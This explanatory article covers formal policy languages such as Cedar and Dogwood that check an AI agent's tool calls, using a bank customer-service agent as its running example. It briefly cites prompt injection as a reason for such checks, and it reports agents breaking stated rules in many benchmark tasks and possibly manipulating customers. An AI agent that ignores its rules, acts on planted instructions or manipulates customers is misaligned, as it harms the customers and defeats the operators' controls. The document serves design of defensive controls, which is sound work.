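# Formal specification languages for policies: how typed rule languages are designed and where they break down

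## What a formal policy language is

A formal policy language is a small artificial language for writing rules about who may do what, when, and under which conditions. It has a fixed grammar and a defined meaning for every sentence, so a machine can interpret each rule in only one way. Software developers use such languages mostly for authorization, which means deciding which users can access which data and functions. More recently, they have begun to use them on AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out.

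A policy is a set of rules written in a formal policy language. A program called the policy engine applies the rules to requests, one at a time. Each request describes a proposed action: who wants to act, what they want to do, on what, and in what context (such as the time of day or the sum of money). The engine evaluates the rules against the request and returns a verdict, usually Allow or Deny, and the surrounding system then performs or refuses the action. Robert Craven, in *Policies, Norms and Actions*, a research report from Imperial College London, uses that last step to distinguish policies from norms. A norm in his sense classes behaviour as good or bad, and a system may violate it, whereas a policy's verdict determines whether the action happens.

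### A bank's agent and its six rules

The example used throughout is a customer-service agent at a retail bank. It comes from *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an August 2026 post by the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent talks to callers and acts for them by calling tools, which are functions in the bank's software with named inputs and outputs.

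| Tool | What it does | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_identity` | checks that callers are who they claim to be | account | verified or not |
| `initiate_transfer` | moves money between the customer's own accounts | account, destination account, amount | confirmation |
| `issue_refund` | reverses a disputed charge | account, charge, amount | refunded or not |
| `file_dispute` | opens a dispute case | account, description | case number |
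| `request_approval` | asks a supervisor to approve a charge | charge | approved or not |
| `send_message` | sends a text to the customer | customer, text | sent or not |

The bank's compliance team already keeps its rules in a prose document written for human staff. R1 to R5 below are five of those rules, slightly shortened.

- **R1.** The agent may issue refunds only from 09:00 to 17:00 UTC, and only of $2,500 or less.
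- **R2.** The agent may not start a transfer unless it has verified the caller's identity for that account in the last 15 minutes.
- **R3.** A refund of more than $500 needs a supervisor's approval of that charge in the last 30 minutes.
- **R4.** Transfers may total at most $50,000 in 12 hours.
- **R5.** A dispute description may not contain a Social Security number.
- **R6.** The agent may not send a message that might manipulate a customer.

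R6 and the `send_message` tool are additions to AWS's example, but compliance documents do contain sentences like R6. AWS's post cites one, about acting in the customer's best financial interest, as a rule that a policy engine cannot enforce.

Suppose that at 14:10 UTC the agent calls `issue_refund` for $800. The request meets both conditions in R1, so R1 permits it. But $800 is more than $500, so R3 applies too, and the engine checks the session record to see whether a supervisor has approved the same charge since 13:40. Approval of a different charge doesn't count. If there is no matching approval, R3 forbids the refund. In AWS's languages, a rule that forbids overrides a rule that permits, so the verdict is Deny.

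### Grammar, types and semantics

A policy language has three layers, and it helps to keep them apart because each catches a different kind of mistake. The examples here are in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, for which Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, give a full formal definition. With its names shortened, the money limit in R1 looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
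when { context.input.amount <= 2500 };
```

The **grammar** defines what an author may write. A Cedar rule has an effect (`permit` or `forbid`), a scope that can narrow the actor, the action and the thing acted on, and optional conditions after `when` or `unless`. The engine cannot read `permit small refunds;` because the line has neither a scope nor a condition in the right form.

**Types** determine which rules make sense. The condition `context.input.amount <= "noon"` obeys the grammar, but it compares a number with text. To catch such errors, the policy author supplies a schema that lists the kinds of things, their attributes and the actions that rules may mention. The type system checks each rule against the schema and rejects this comparison. It would also reject a misspelt attribute such as `amuont`. Cedar runs these checks before any request arrives.

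The **semantics** of a policy language determine what its rules mean, and therefore which requests are allowed or denied. The condition `context.input.amount <= 2500` is true for a refund of 2,500 and false for one of 2,501. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies to it and no `forbid` rule does, and denies it otherwise. Cutler and colleagues wrote this definition in Lean, a programming language with a proof assistant, and proved, among other things, that Cedar denies every request that no rule permits.

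A rule can pass the checks in all three layers and still be the wrong rule. A limit mistyped as 25000 instead of 2500 passes every check. The right number in the wrong unit also passes. AWS warns that the document's "$2,500" and the tool's `amount` must agree. If `amount` is in cents, the rule above caps refunds at $25.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

A sentence is ambiguous if it has more than one reading and nothing in it shows which one the author meant. AWS gives the example "No more than three transfers per hour", where the limit could apply to each caller or to each account. A customer who makes two transfers from each of two accounts within the hour breaks the per-caller limit but not the per-account limit. If two callers each make two transfers from a joint account within the hour, they break the per-account limit but not the per-caller limit. Both readings are easy to write in a formal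 language, but they are different rules.

Vagueness is something else. A word is vague if it has one meaning but no sharp boundary, so that some cases are neither clearly in nor clearly out. Take "No manipulative messages". A reminder that a card payment falls due on Friday is not manipulative. A false warning that the account will close tonight unless the customer takes out a loan clearly is. What about "Most customers in your position choose the premium account", if that is true and the premium account earns the bank more? A reader who hesitates here is not torn between two readings of the rule. There is one reading, and it runs out. (Why vague words behave this way is a question for later.)

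Lawyers have drawn the same distinction for decades. Engholm's *Logic and Laws* (1976) separates the vagueness of terms such as "reasonable" and "undue" from ambiguity in the meaning of words and ambiguity in sentence structure. His example of structural ambiguity is a statute of the form "A or B and C", under which killing during a felony, or killing with a firearm and with premeditation, is first-degree murder. The premeditation requirement could apply to both kinds of killing or only to killing with a firearm. An armed robber who accidentally stabs a victim to death in a scuffle is guilty of first-degree murder only under the second reading.

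Engholm also concedes that the categories overlap in practice. In one of his cases, Pennsylvania courts had to decide whether a man who shot his neighbour's cat had killed a "domestic animal". The trial court treated the term as vague and left it to the jury. The appeal court found a statutory definition that listed horses, cattle, sheep, goats and pigs, and held that the cat was not a domestic animal and the man had committed no crime. The definition removed the doubt but produced a result that few people would have chosen.

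That suggests that types and semantics remove ambiguity but not vagueness, a claim to test on real languages and rules. Each reading of an ambiguous sentence corresponds to a different formula, so an author who writes a formula has to pick one reading. But an author can also write a term `manipulative(message)`, declare that it is true or false of every message, and build grammatical, well-typed rules on it without settling which borderline messages are manipulative.

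R4 shows why the first half needs a qualification. "Transfers may total at most $50,000" leaves open whether a blocked transfer counts towards the total. AWS reports that its translation tool chose to count all attempts, including blocked ones, as the safer option for a cap. The formula does this by adding up "request" events in the session's record. But *Authoring temporal policies*, AWS's documentation for the same service, defines a request event as one recorded for each *authorized* request, and lists denied requests separately. Suppose the agent has moved $30,000, tries to move $25,000 more and fails, and then tries $10,000. If the failed attempt counts, the total is $65,000 and the engine denies the last transfer; otherwise, the total is $40,000 and the transfer goes through. So the formula has a single meaning only once someone has decided what goes into the record, and an author can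 inherit that decision without noticing it.

### Evaluation and analysis

Evaluation determines the verdict on one request, while analysis answers questions about all possible requests. For example, analysis can ask whether the agent can ever refund more than $500 without an approval, whether a rule applies to any request, or whether the old and new policies always agree. Testing a few hundred requests cannot settle such questions, because the exception may be a request that nobody tested.

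People asked questions of this kind well before there were policy engines. In the late 1930s the Prudential Life Insurance Company used two supposedly equivalent sets of rules for rearranging premium schedules. Engholm relates that a mathematician went through them and found four situations in which they gave different results. Layman Allen (1957), in *Symbolic Logic*, did a similar check on his own redraft of an American tax provision on prizes and awards. The provision's outcome depended on five yes-or-no facts, so he listed all 2⁵ = 32 combinations and showed that the old and new texts agreed on each.

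Allen's table is a procedure that always finishes and always gives the right answer. A class of questions is decidable if such a procedure exists for it. Decidable questions can still be slow to answer. Each added fact doubles the number of rows in the table, so thirty facts need more than a billion rows. Some classes of questions are undecidable. For general-purpose programming languages, no procedure can tell for every pair of programs whether the two always behave alike. This is one reason designers of policy languages leave out some features. Cedar, for instance, has no general loops.

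Tables are also impractical once rules compare sums of money and times of day. The usual tool for such rules is an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula over numbers, strings, sets and the like, or shows that there are none. To compare two Cedar policies, the analysis tool builds a formula that is true of exactly those requests that one policy allows and the other denies. Any solution the solver finds is a concrete request on which the policies differ. Cutler and colleagues illustrate this with a to-do-list application in which interns may look up their own lists but may not create new ones. A plausible rewrite of the rules blocked interns from doing either, and the solver produced an intern's blocked look-up as the counterexample. On their example policies, encoding and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

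The mistakes that analysis catches are often ones a careful reader would miss. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that gives a discount on orders of at least 50 units, except for limited-edition products. Somebody then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. This loosens the rule, even though adding a condition looks like tightening it. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the engine used to refuse the discount, now gets it.

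Undecidability and vagueness are separate obstacles, but they are easy to confuse because both leave a question open. There is a definite answer to whether two programs always agree, even when no general method can find it, but there may be no definite answer to whether a borderline message is manipulative.

### Origins, and the turn to AI agents

Policy languages in computing grew out of access control. Programmers commonly write access checks into the application itself, as nested "if not" clauses. According to Cutler and colleagues, they drop a "not" or nest the conditions badly, and such mistakes account for four of the top 25 security weaknesses of 2023. Cutler and colleagues add that auditors have to read program code to learn who may do what, and that changing the rules means changing the program. The alternative, known as "policies as code", moves the rules into a separate text, written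 in its own language, and leaves one line in the application that calls the engine that evaluates them.

The other source is legal drafting. Allen, then a research fellow at Yale Law School, proposed that drafters break a statute into its elementary statements and mark the logical links between them with explicit symbols. He applied the method to a section of the Uniform Sales Act that lets a seller cancel a sale if three conditions hold. The section leaves unclear whether each condition is one of several grounds for cancellation or the only one, so a single sentence has 2³ = 8 readings. Allen kept the plain word "or" in his notation for drafters who wanted to stay ambiguous. A policy engine cannot offer that option because it has to return a verdict. Allen also kept general terms. When he broke down a rule on breaches of contract "so material as to justify a refusal" to perform, he put the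 whole phrase in one box without analysing it.

AI agents have brought formal policy languages a new audience. AWS argues that nobody can predict a language model's decisions with certainty, and that attackers can plant instructions in the text the model reads (prompt injection). Telling the model to behave is therefore not a security control. But the model can affect the world only through tools, so a separate program can check every tool call before it takes effect. AWS has a commercial interest in this argument, though the argument doesn't depend on its product. The check protects only against calls that pass through it. AWS considers prose too ambiguous for writing the rules, and ordinary programming languages too hard to analyse.

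Agents also choose the order of their actions as they go, which is why R2, R3 and R4 all refer to the past. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) points out that in older applications, fixed program logic enforced the order of steps, and access control could treat each action separately. AWS made Cedar-based checks on agents' tool calls generally available in March 2026. In August, InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reported the release of Dogwood, a policy language whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions.

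Both services also offer to translate prose rules automatically, and that step may be the weakest. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and named specification, the writing of the formal rule, as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations were correct in meaning. Those translations were into PDDL, a language for planning problems, not policies, and the reviewers give most of their main findings the lowest grade of certainty. These results are weak evidence of how often a translator would get R1 wrong, but they are reason enough to examine the prose rules closely before translating them.

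## Sorting the sentences: which rules can be formalized at all

A compliance document mixes rules with definitions, background and reasons, and it often puts two rules in one sentence. Anyone translating it into a policy language must first split the text into individual rules and decide which ones the language can express.

### Splitting the document

AWS's authoring tool starts by breaking a document into "atomic" rules, each about a particular tool or set of tools and enforceable on its own. According to AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, a complete rule states who may act, what they may do, and under which conditions. R2 has all three parts, but "Allow transfers" gives only the action, so the document's owner has to supply the rest.

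Splitting a rule can change its meaning. R1 contains two requirements, one about business hours and one about the $2,500 limit. If each became its own `permit` rule, a $9,000 refund at noon would be allowed because it meets the hours requirement, and one applicable `permit` is enough. The two requirements have to stay together as conditions of one `permit`, which is how AWS's tool writes R1, or become two `forbid` rules alongside a general `permit`.

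Translation can also leave sentences out. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a coverage check, which confirms that each relevant requirement in the prose has at least one formal rule. AWS's service makes this fairly easy because it returns each result with the fragment of prose it came from and marks what it could not convert as NOT_TRANSLATABLE (*list_policy_generation_assets*). An author can compare the fragments with the original to find missing sentences, but this doesn't confirm that the rules are correct.

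### Four grounds for setting a rule aside

AWS gives four reasons why its tool sets a rule aside before translating it. Some come from limits of AWS's product, and others would apply to any policy engine.

A duty to act in the customer's best financial interest names no tool, input or user, so the engine has no request to judge. AWS would put it in the agent's instructions, evaluations and training instead. Any such engine has this limit, because it can only judge requests. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that checks each tool call against what the agent has done so far, and they concede that it cannot see behaviour that never appears as a tool call. The bank's agent could mislead a caller in conversation without calling any tool.

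Other rules require a change to the text instead of a verdict. AWS gives the example of redacting Social Security numbers from a dispute description before the bank stores it. AWS's engine can refuse the filing, as R5 requires, but it cannot edit the text. This limit is a design choice. Wazuh's *Policy model*, the documentation of another security product, describes rules that can block a prompt, redact it or only log it. An author who needs redaction can use such a product or add a redaction step elsewhere in the system.

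Sometimes the language lacks a construct that a rule needs. AWS cannot translate "Deny wire transfers on weekends and U.S. federal bank holidays" because Dogwood has no weekday function and no holiday calendar. FEEL, a language for business rules, does have a "day of week" function, according to Trisotech's *Date & Time*. Cedar's date type, as described in *datetime extension*, has a method that cuts a timestamp down to its day, so an author could list the closed days one by one. This workaround is clumsy, because the list would contain more than a hundred dates a year and need renewing every December.

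Finally, a rule may depend on facts the engine doesn't have. AWS's example is a cap of ten transfers a day across all of a customer's concurrent sessions. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition can use only events from the current session. A session is a series of requests with the same ID, which the calling software supplies, and a new ID starts a new count. Conditions can cover at most the last 24 hours, so a monthly cap would fail as well. These are product limits, since another vendor could keep a single, longer history for each customer. But no engine can use facts it never receives. AWS's engine checks requests that pass through its gateway, so it would miss a transfer the customer makes at a branch counter.

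### How many rules a program can check

The Carnegie Mellon University study *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) counted how many rules for AI agents ordinary program code could enforce. It first reviewed 80 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of agents that use tools. Forty-nine of them, or 61%, state no rules at all. One benchmark, for example, expects the agent to refuse to forge a passport but never tells it to put safety before obedience. Another 19, or 24%, state only goals whose key term is undefined, such as refusing anything "unsafe". In total, 85% have no verifiable requirement. Seven benchmarks do, and the other five gave too little information to classify.

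Hong and colleagues found that the usual problem was missing rules, not ambiguous ones. They also tried to recover the unstated rules from the test data and kept finding conflicts. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead counts as qualified after recent discussions. In another, it is supposed to answer nearly the same question in different words, so no single rule fits both.

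They then classified the requirements in three benchmarks, for an airline's customer-service agent (τ²-Bench), an in-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) and an assistant for medical records (MedAgentBench). They excluded sentences that gave information, such as what a user's profile contains, and demands that the agent's behaviour cannot meet, such as a ban on storing personal data permanently. In the airline policy, for example, only 51 of the 120 sentences were requirements on the agent. For each remaining requirement, the researchers asked whether any of six kinds of program check, which they call symbolic guardrails, could enforce it.

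| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable | Share of enforceable ones that input checks alone cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) | 66% |

An input check compares a tool's inputs with other data, for instance to confirm that a ticket belongs to the user who wants to cancel it. Input checks and other simple checks, such as asking the user to confirm, cover 95% of the 93 enforceable requirements. Only five require recording earlier steps or tracking where information flows, compared with three of the bank's six rules.

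Four kinds of requirement recur among the 33 that the checks cannot enforce:

- Requirements on manner, such as that a medical assistant stay neutral.
- Bans on made-up information.
- Requirements to follow a set procedure, such as asking for the user's details before the trip details.
- Requirements that take common sense to apply. The airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the user "explicitly" asks for it, and somebody has to judge what counts as asking.

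Rewording makes it possible to formalize some of these. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user replies with exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that, but a customer who writes "I'd like compensation, please" fails the test. They treat such rewording as an engineering tradeoff between implementation effort and the remaining risk.

The 74% depends on which policies were counted. Hong and colleagues chose benchmarks that already stated verifiable rules, and all of them involve agents with a narrow job. A compliance document full of standards would score lower. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so they generated one. A language model wrote 50 of its 88 rules, and an automated hazard analysis produced the other 38 without expert judgement. Leaving that policy out raises the share to 59 of 69, or 86%.

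The researchers call their figure a conservative lower bound because they may have missed useful kinds of check. But it could equally be too high for someone writing rules for a policy engine, because one of their six kinds of check replaces the model's reply with a fixed template, which an engine that only permits or denies cannot do. Input checks, the kind closest to a plain Cedar condition, cover about 61 of the 126 requirements, or just under half.

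Even so, the sorting is useful. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and setting. The checks made such violations impossible by construction, and success rates rose, though not every increase was statistically significant. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5, and newer ones may break fewer rules without the checks.

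### Sorting the bank's rules

| Rule | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | translate | the request contains the amount, and the engine has a clock |
| R2 | translate | the session's history shows the verification |
| R3 | translate | the request contains the amount, and the history shows the approval |
| R4 | translate as a cap per session | the engine cannot add up transfers across sessions |
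| R5 | translate, with a detector | an outside check looks for the number in the text |
| R6 | set aside | the condition is a standard |

The problem with R4 is the most likely to go unnoticed. The rule doesn't state whose transfers it caps. A bank would presumably mean one customer's, but AWS's formula adds up the transfers in one session. If each call gets its own session, a customer who moves $50,000, hangs up and calls again starts from zero. Changing the rules can also reset the total, because AWS ends open sessions when somebody adds or updates a rule about history, and the new sessions start with an empty record.

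Missing history makes a cap too loose, but it makes prerequisites such as R2 and R3 too strict. If a supervisor approved the charge during an earlier call, the engine has no record of the approval and refuses the refund. The bank will hear complaints only about the prerequisites. A cap per customer belongs in the transfer software, because that software handles every session. Hong and colleagues found that developers often neglect this option. The airline benchmark's tools, for example, let the agent cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken.

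R5 can be formalized with the help of an outside detector. AWS's translation sends the description to a detector for Social Security numbers and denies the filing if the detector's confidence is at least 0.2, the default when a rule names no threshold. The detector can make mistakes, but everyone can agree on what counts as a mistake, because a string of digits either is a Social Security number or isn't. Some newer languages would accept R6 in a similar way. *Sapien* (2026) presents one in which a rule can contain a condition in plain English, which a language model judges. R6 would then depend on the model's judgment of which messages are manipulative.

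### What happens if R6 is forced through

R6 is easier to mis-sort than the rule about the customer's best interest because it names an actor and a tool. But its condition, "might manipulate a customer", is a standard, a norm in evaluative terms that takes judgement to apply. AWS lists such "subjective conditions" among common mistakes and replaces a "reasonable" transfer with one of less than $10,000. That fix requires a number in the request, such as a transfer's amount, but `send_message` takes only a customer and a text.

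An author under pressure to cover every sentence could still write this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_message", resource)
when { context.input.text like "*act now*" ||
       context.input.text like "*last chance*" };
```

The rule is grammatical and well typed, and it wouldn't trigger the warning AWS's service gives for generated policies that would allow or deny everything or nothing. But it blocks "Friday is your last chance to dispute this charge", which may be true and useful, and lets through "Most customers in your position choose the premium account".

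In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) of the security company Sondera used language models to translate the 88-rule medical policy into Cedar. They left out many rules that would need a classifier, such as a ban on helping to re-identify patients. But they turned "Retrieve only what's needed" into a ban on requests for more than 50 records. In code comments, they call 50 a heuristic and say legitimate requests are typically for 10 records or fewer. An agent that needs one record can therefore fetch 50 without breaking the Cedar rule. The limit blocked 139 requests in recorded runs, but the count doesn't separate excessive requests from necessary ones.

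Another rule in the policy forbids marking an order as urgent unless the user said it was urgent. A separate program searches the user's messages for expressions such as "rush", "hurry" and "right away", and passes the result to the Cedar rule as true or false. As described, the search would also count "there's no hurry" as a request for urgency.

Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of ordinary benchmark tasks, which were not meant to provoke violations. The Cedar rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record. The paper presents this as evidence of wider coverage, but it did not measure whether agents could still do their work, so the figures don't distinguish real violations from rules that are too strict. The two rules that blocked most often both concern user confirmation, so crude thresholds can explain at most some of the blocks.

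Formalizing R6 anyway could also weaken the protection the bank already has. Hong and colleagues point out that developers can delete a requirement from the agent's prompt to save space once a check enforces it. If the bank did that with R6, the agent would have no instruction not to manipulate customers, only a filter for two phrases.

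## Fixing the vocabulary and the types

Before the bank can translate R1 through R5, it needs a fixed vocabulary. Words such as "transfer", "approval" and "recently" have to become names and numbers that the engine can look up in a request or in the session's record. The schema lists the names, and choosing them settles details that people reading the prose fill in without noticing.

### Four gaps in the prose

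AWS warns authors about four such gaps. The examples below are written in Dogwood and use the bank's tools, with names shortened. Every condition on earlier events must contain the line `eventResource: resource`, which limits the search to events on the same resource as the current request.

"The agent may start a transfer after an identity check" could mean that the agent must have asked for a check or that the caller must have passed one. AWS has separate names for the two events, `request` and `response`, so whoever writes the rule has to pick one.

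```
// the agent has asked for a check
permit (principal, action == Action::"initiate_transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 15m Action::"verify_identity"::request{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.account: context.input.account
  }
};

// the caller has passed a check
permit (principal, action == Action::"initiate_transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 15m Action::"verify_identity"::response{
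    eventResource: resource,
    input.account: context.input.account,
    output.verified: true
  }
};
```

In these rules, `input.account` belongs to the earlier event and `context.input.account` to the transfer being decided. If a caller fails the check and the agent starts a transfer anyway, the first rule permits it and the second doesn't. The second rule needs its last condition because a `response` event shows only that the tool returned a result, which could be "not verified".

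Outcomes work well for prerequisites like this one, but poorly for caps. InfoQ describes three $2,000 transfers that arrive at the same moment. None has finished, so none has produced a `response`, and a cap that adds up responses does not include any of the three. Counting attempts is also difficult because AWS records denied calls separately, as `error` events. A cap on all attempts would have to count both `request` and `error` events, but a permitted call whose tool fails produces one of each and would be counted twice.

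The second gap is a missing time window. "A refund of more than $500 needs a recent approval" has no translation until somebody decides what "recent" means, because AWS requires a window in every condition on the past. One reading is 30 minutes, as in R3:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m Action::"request_approval"::response{
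    eventResource: resource,
    input.charge: context.input.charge,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The other rule is the same with `4h` in place of `30m`. If a supervisor approved the charge at 11:00 and the agent tries to issue the refund at 14:10, only the 30-minute rule blocks it. Windows also slide, because they are measured back from the time of the request. If a "per day" limit on refunds uses a 24-hour window, a refund at 22:00 still counts at 09:00 the next morning, although many readers would expect the count to restart at midnight. AWS says that a reset at a calendar boundary needs a different control.

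A count also needs a key, the field that determines which events belong together. "No more than three refunds an hour" could apply to each account or to the whole session. The rule per account looks like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (refunds: Long). (
    (count for (t: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 1h (
        Action::"issue_refund"::request{
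          eventResource: resource,
          input.account: context.input.account
        } && tp(t)
      )
    )) == refunds && refunds > 3
  )
};
```

It counts the last hour's refund requests for the account in the current call, names the total `refunds`, and forbids the call if that total is more than 3. Without the line that begins `input.account`, the same rule counts every refund request in the session during that hour. If the agent has just refunded two charges on a caller's first account and one on the second, another refund on the second account is the fourth in the session but only the second on that account, so only the session-wide rule blocks it.

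Finally, "Refunds stop at three an hour" leaves unclear whether the third refund goes through. The count includes the current request, so the rule above, which ends in `refunds > 3`, blocks the fourth refund, while `refunds >= 3` would block the third. AWS's examples use both operators. Its $50,000 cap uses `>`, so a customer can reach exactly $50,000, while a sample budget of 3,000 in its documentation uses `>=` and blocks the third transfer of 1,000.

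Policy prose often omits the comparison that a rule needs. Enfascination's *When policies are written by humans*, a blog post on turning law into code, gives the example of a job that requires "five years of experience" and "three letters of reference". An applicant with six years is probably eligible, but the employer might reasonably send back an application with four letters. In that case, the first requirement needs `>=` and the second needs `==`, even though they are phrased the same way.

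### "A or B and C"

Other ambiguities come from sentence structure, and better names don't remove them. Suppose the bank's document contains a rule with the same structure as Engholm's murder statute: "The agent may refund a charge if it is a duplicate or the customer reports fraud and a supervisor approves." If A stands for the duplicate, B for the report and C for the approval, the rule can mean either "(A or B) and C" or "A or (B and C)". The two readings differ when the charge is a duplicate (A is true) and no supervisor has approved the refund (C is false).

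Most programming languages, and Cedar with them, settle this by precedence. The operator `&&` (and) binds more tightly than `||` (or), just as multiplication binds more tightly than addition. `A || B && C` therefore means "A or (B and C)", and duplicates need no approval. An author who wants the other reading can add brackets or use two clauses, because a Cedar rule applies only if all its `when` clauses are true, as Cedar's guide to policy construction explains:

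```
when { A || B }
when { C }
```

Operator precedence gives a rule only one reading, but that reading may be the wrong one. An author who copies the English word order and forgets the convention gets the looser rule, and no check detects the mistake.

The alternative is layout, which is unreliable in ordinary prose. Enfascination compares the job requirements above with a second list that has the same layout: "Ph.D.", "J.D.", "M.A." Applicants need everything on the first list but only one item from the second, and readers know this only because they know how hiring works. The implied "or" in the second list is inclusive, since nobody would reject an applicant for having two degrees. Cedar's `||` is always inclusive, so an author who means "one or the other but not both" has to write that out.

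Zech (2024), in *Paralanguage*, a thesis at Brown University, designed a language in which layout does the work reliably. Paralanguage policies describe how a program may handle personal data, and a tool checks the program's source code against them. Indentation alone turned out to be risky, because one stray indent could produce a different policy that was still valid. Zech replaced it with numbered clauses, as in statutes, and banned the mixing of "and" and "or" at the same level. In that style, the second reading of the refund rule would be:

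```
1. the charge is a duplicate
or
2. both of these hold:
   A. the customer reports fraud
   and
   B. a supervisor approves
```

This takes more space, and deep nesting is hard to read. Some of Zech's first attempts at real policies needed more than the five levels of nesting that the prototype supports. Moving conditions into named definitions solved the problem, and Zech found the rewritten policies easier to read, though they took longer to write.

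### Cedar's data model

Besides listing tool names, a schema can describe the things the rules are about. Cedar's data model has a small set of parts for this.

The basic unit is the entity, which has a type and an ID, such as `Account::"7731"`. Customers, accounts and agents can all be entities. An entity can have named attributes, whose values can be numbers, text, Booleans, sets, records or references to other entities. An account might have an `owner` attribute that refers to a customer. Cedar compares entities by type and ID, so two accounts with different IDs are distinct even if their attributes are identical.

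Entities can also have parents, which gives Cedar its hierarchy. If an agent belongs to the team "refunds", and that team belongs to the team "phone", then `principal in Team::"phone"` is true of the agent. A chain of parents can be any length, but it cannot form a cycle.

Actions are entities too. The schema declares for each action which types of principal (the one who acts) and resource (the thing acted on) it applies to, and what further information the request contains. A small schema for the bank could look like this, in the notation that Cedar's design proposals set out:

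```
entity Team in [Team];
entity Agent in [Team];
entity Customer;
entity Account {
  owner: Customer,
  frozen: Bool,
  refundLimit?: Long
};

action issue_refund appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [Account],
  context: { input: { charge: String, amount: Long } }
};
action send_message appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [Customer],
  context: { input: { text: String } }
};
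```

`Long` is Cedar's type for whole numbers. The question mark makes `refundLimit` optional, since only some accounts have their own limit. In this schema the account is the resource of a refund, while in AWS's version it is a piece of text among the tool's inputs.

Cedar's designers advise giving each action one kind of resource. An action called `viewPhoto` is better than a general `view`, because the schema then guarantees that the resource is a photo and the rule doesn't have to test for it.

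### How the validator checks a rule

Cedar's validator, the program that checks rules against the schema, starts by listing every combination of action, principal type and resource type that the schema allows. Each combination is called a request environment. The bank's schema has two: an agent refunds a charge on an account, or an agent sends a message to a customer. The validator checks each rule once in each environment, and the rule has to pass in both. According to Cutler and colleagues, validation time is usually proportional to the size of the policies times the number of actions.

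Suppose the bank wants to stop everything that concerns a frozen account:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { resource.frozen };
```

The validator rejects this rule. The rule passes in the refund environment but fails in the message environment, where the resource is a customer, because customers have no `frozen` attribute. The corrected condition is `resource is Account && resource.frozen`.

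To accept the correction, the validator has to determine that the second half never runs on a customer. It does this with two types, `True` and `False`, for expressions whose result is known before they run. These are called singleton types because each has only one value. In the message environment, `resource is Account` has the type `False`. An `&&` whose left side is false never evaluates its right side, so the validator skips `resource.frozen` there. In the refund environment, the left side has the type `True`, so the validator checks the right side too.

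The same two types expose rules that can never apply. Here the author has confused the message's recipient with an account:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_message", resource)
when { resource is Account };
```

The condition has the type `False` in every environment, and the validator warns that the rule has no effect. Without the warning, the bank might believe for months that it was blocking messages. The validator also warns about a condition that has the type `True` in every environment, because the rule may apply far more widely than its author intended.

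These warnings depend on types, not values. Cedar's operator guide notes that the validator gives `3 == 4` the ordinary type `Boolean` because it does not compare the numbers. A refund rule with the condition "at most 2,500 and more than 3,000" can never apply, but it passes without a warning. Detecting the contradiction requires analysis with an SMT solver.

Optional attributes need one more device. Of the next two rules, the validator accepts the first and rejects the second:

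```
// accepted
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when {
  resource has refundLimit &&
  context.input.amount <= resource.refundLimit
};

// rejected
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= resource.refundLimit };
```

The second rule reads an attribute that some accounts don't have. In the first rule, the `has` test gives the validator what Cutler and colleagues call a capability, which records that `resource.refundLimit` exists whenever the test is true. The validator can use this capability when checking the right side of `&&`, because that side runs only if the test succeeds. The validator would reject the rule if the two sides were swapped. It would also reject the rule if `||` replaced `&&`, because the right side would then run only on accounts without a limit.

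Cutler and colleagues proved in Lean that these checks have a property they call validation soundness. If a rule passes the checks, and the request and the data match the schema, evaluating the rule gives true or false and never fails on a mismatched type or a missing attribute. Cedar's documentation of the validator lists exceptions. A sum can become too large for Cedar's 64-bit numbers, and a rule can refer to an attribute of an entity that the application never supplied. The work on the proofs also uncovered several bugs in the design.

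### What types do not catch

The proof concerns only errors during evaluation, and three kinds of mistake get past the types.

The first is the wrong unit, which can turn R1's $2,500 limit into $25 because `Long` is a number without a unit. A schema can make this mistake harder by declaring the amount as a record, `amount: { cents: Long }`. The validator would then reject `context.input.amount <= 2500` because it compares a record with a number. The author would have to write `context.input.amount.cents`, and would probably notice that the limit should be 250000. But the software that builds the request must still put cents in that field, and the types can't check that it does. Cedar also has a `decimal` type for numbers such as 2500.00, which would rule out a comparison with a plain 2500. But Cedar's arithmetic works only on whole numbers, so a rule could not add two decimals.

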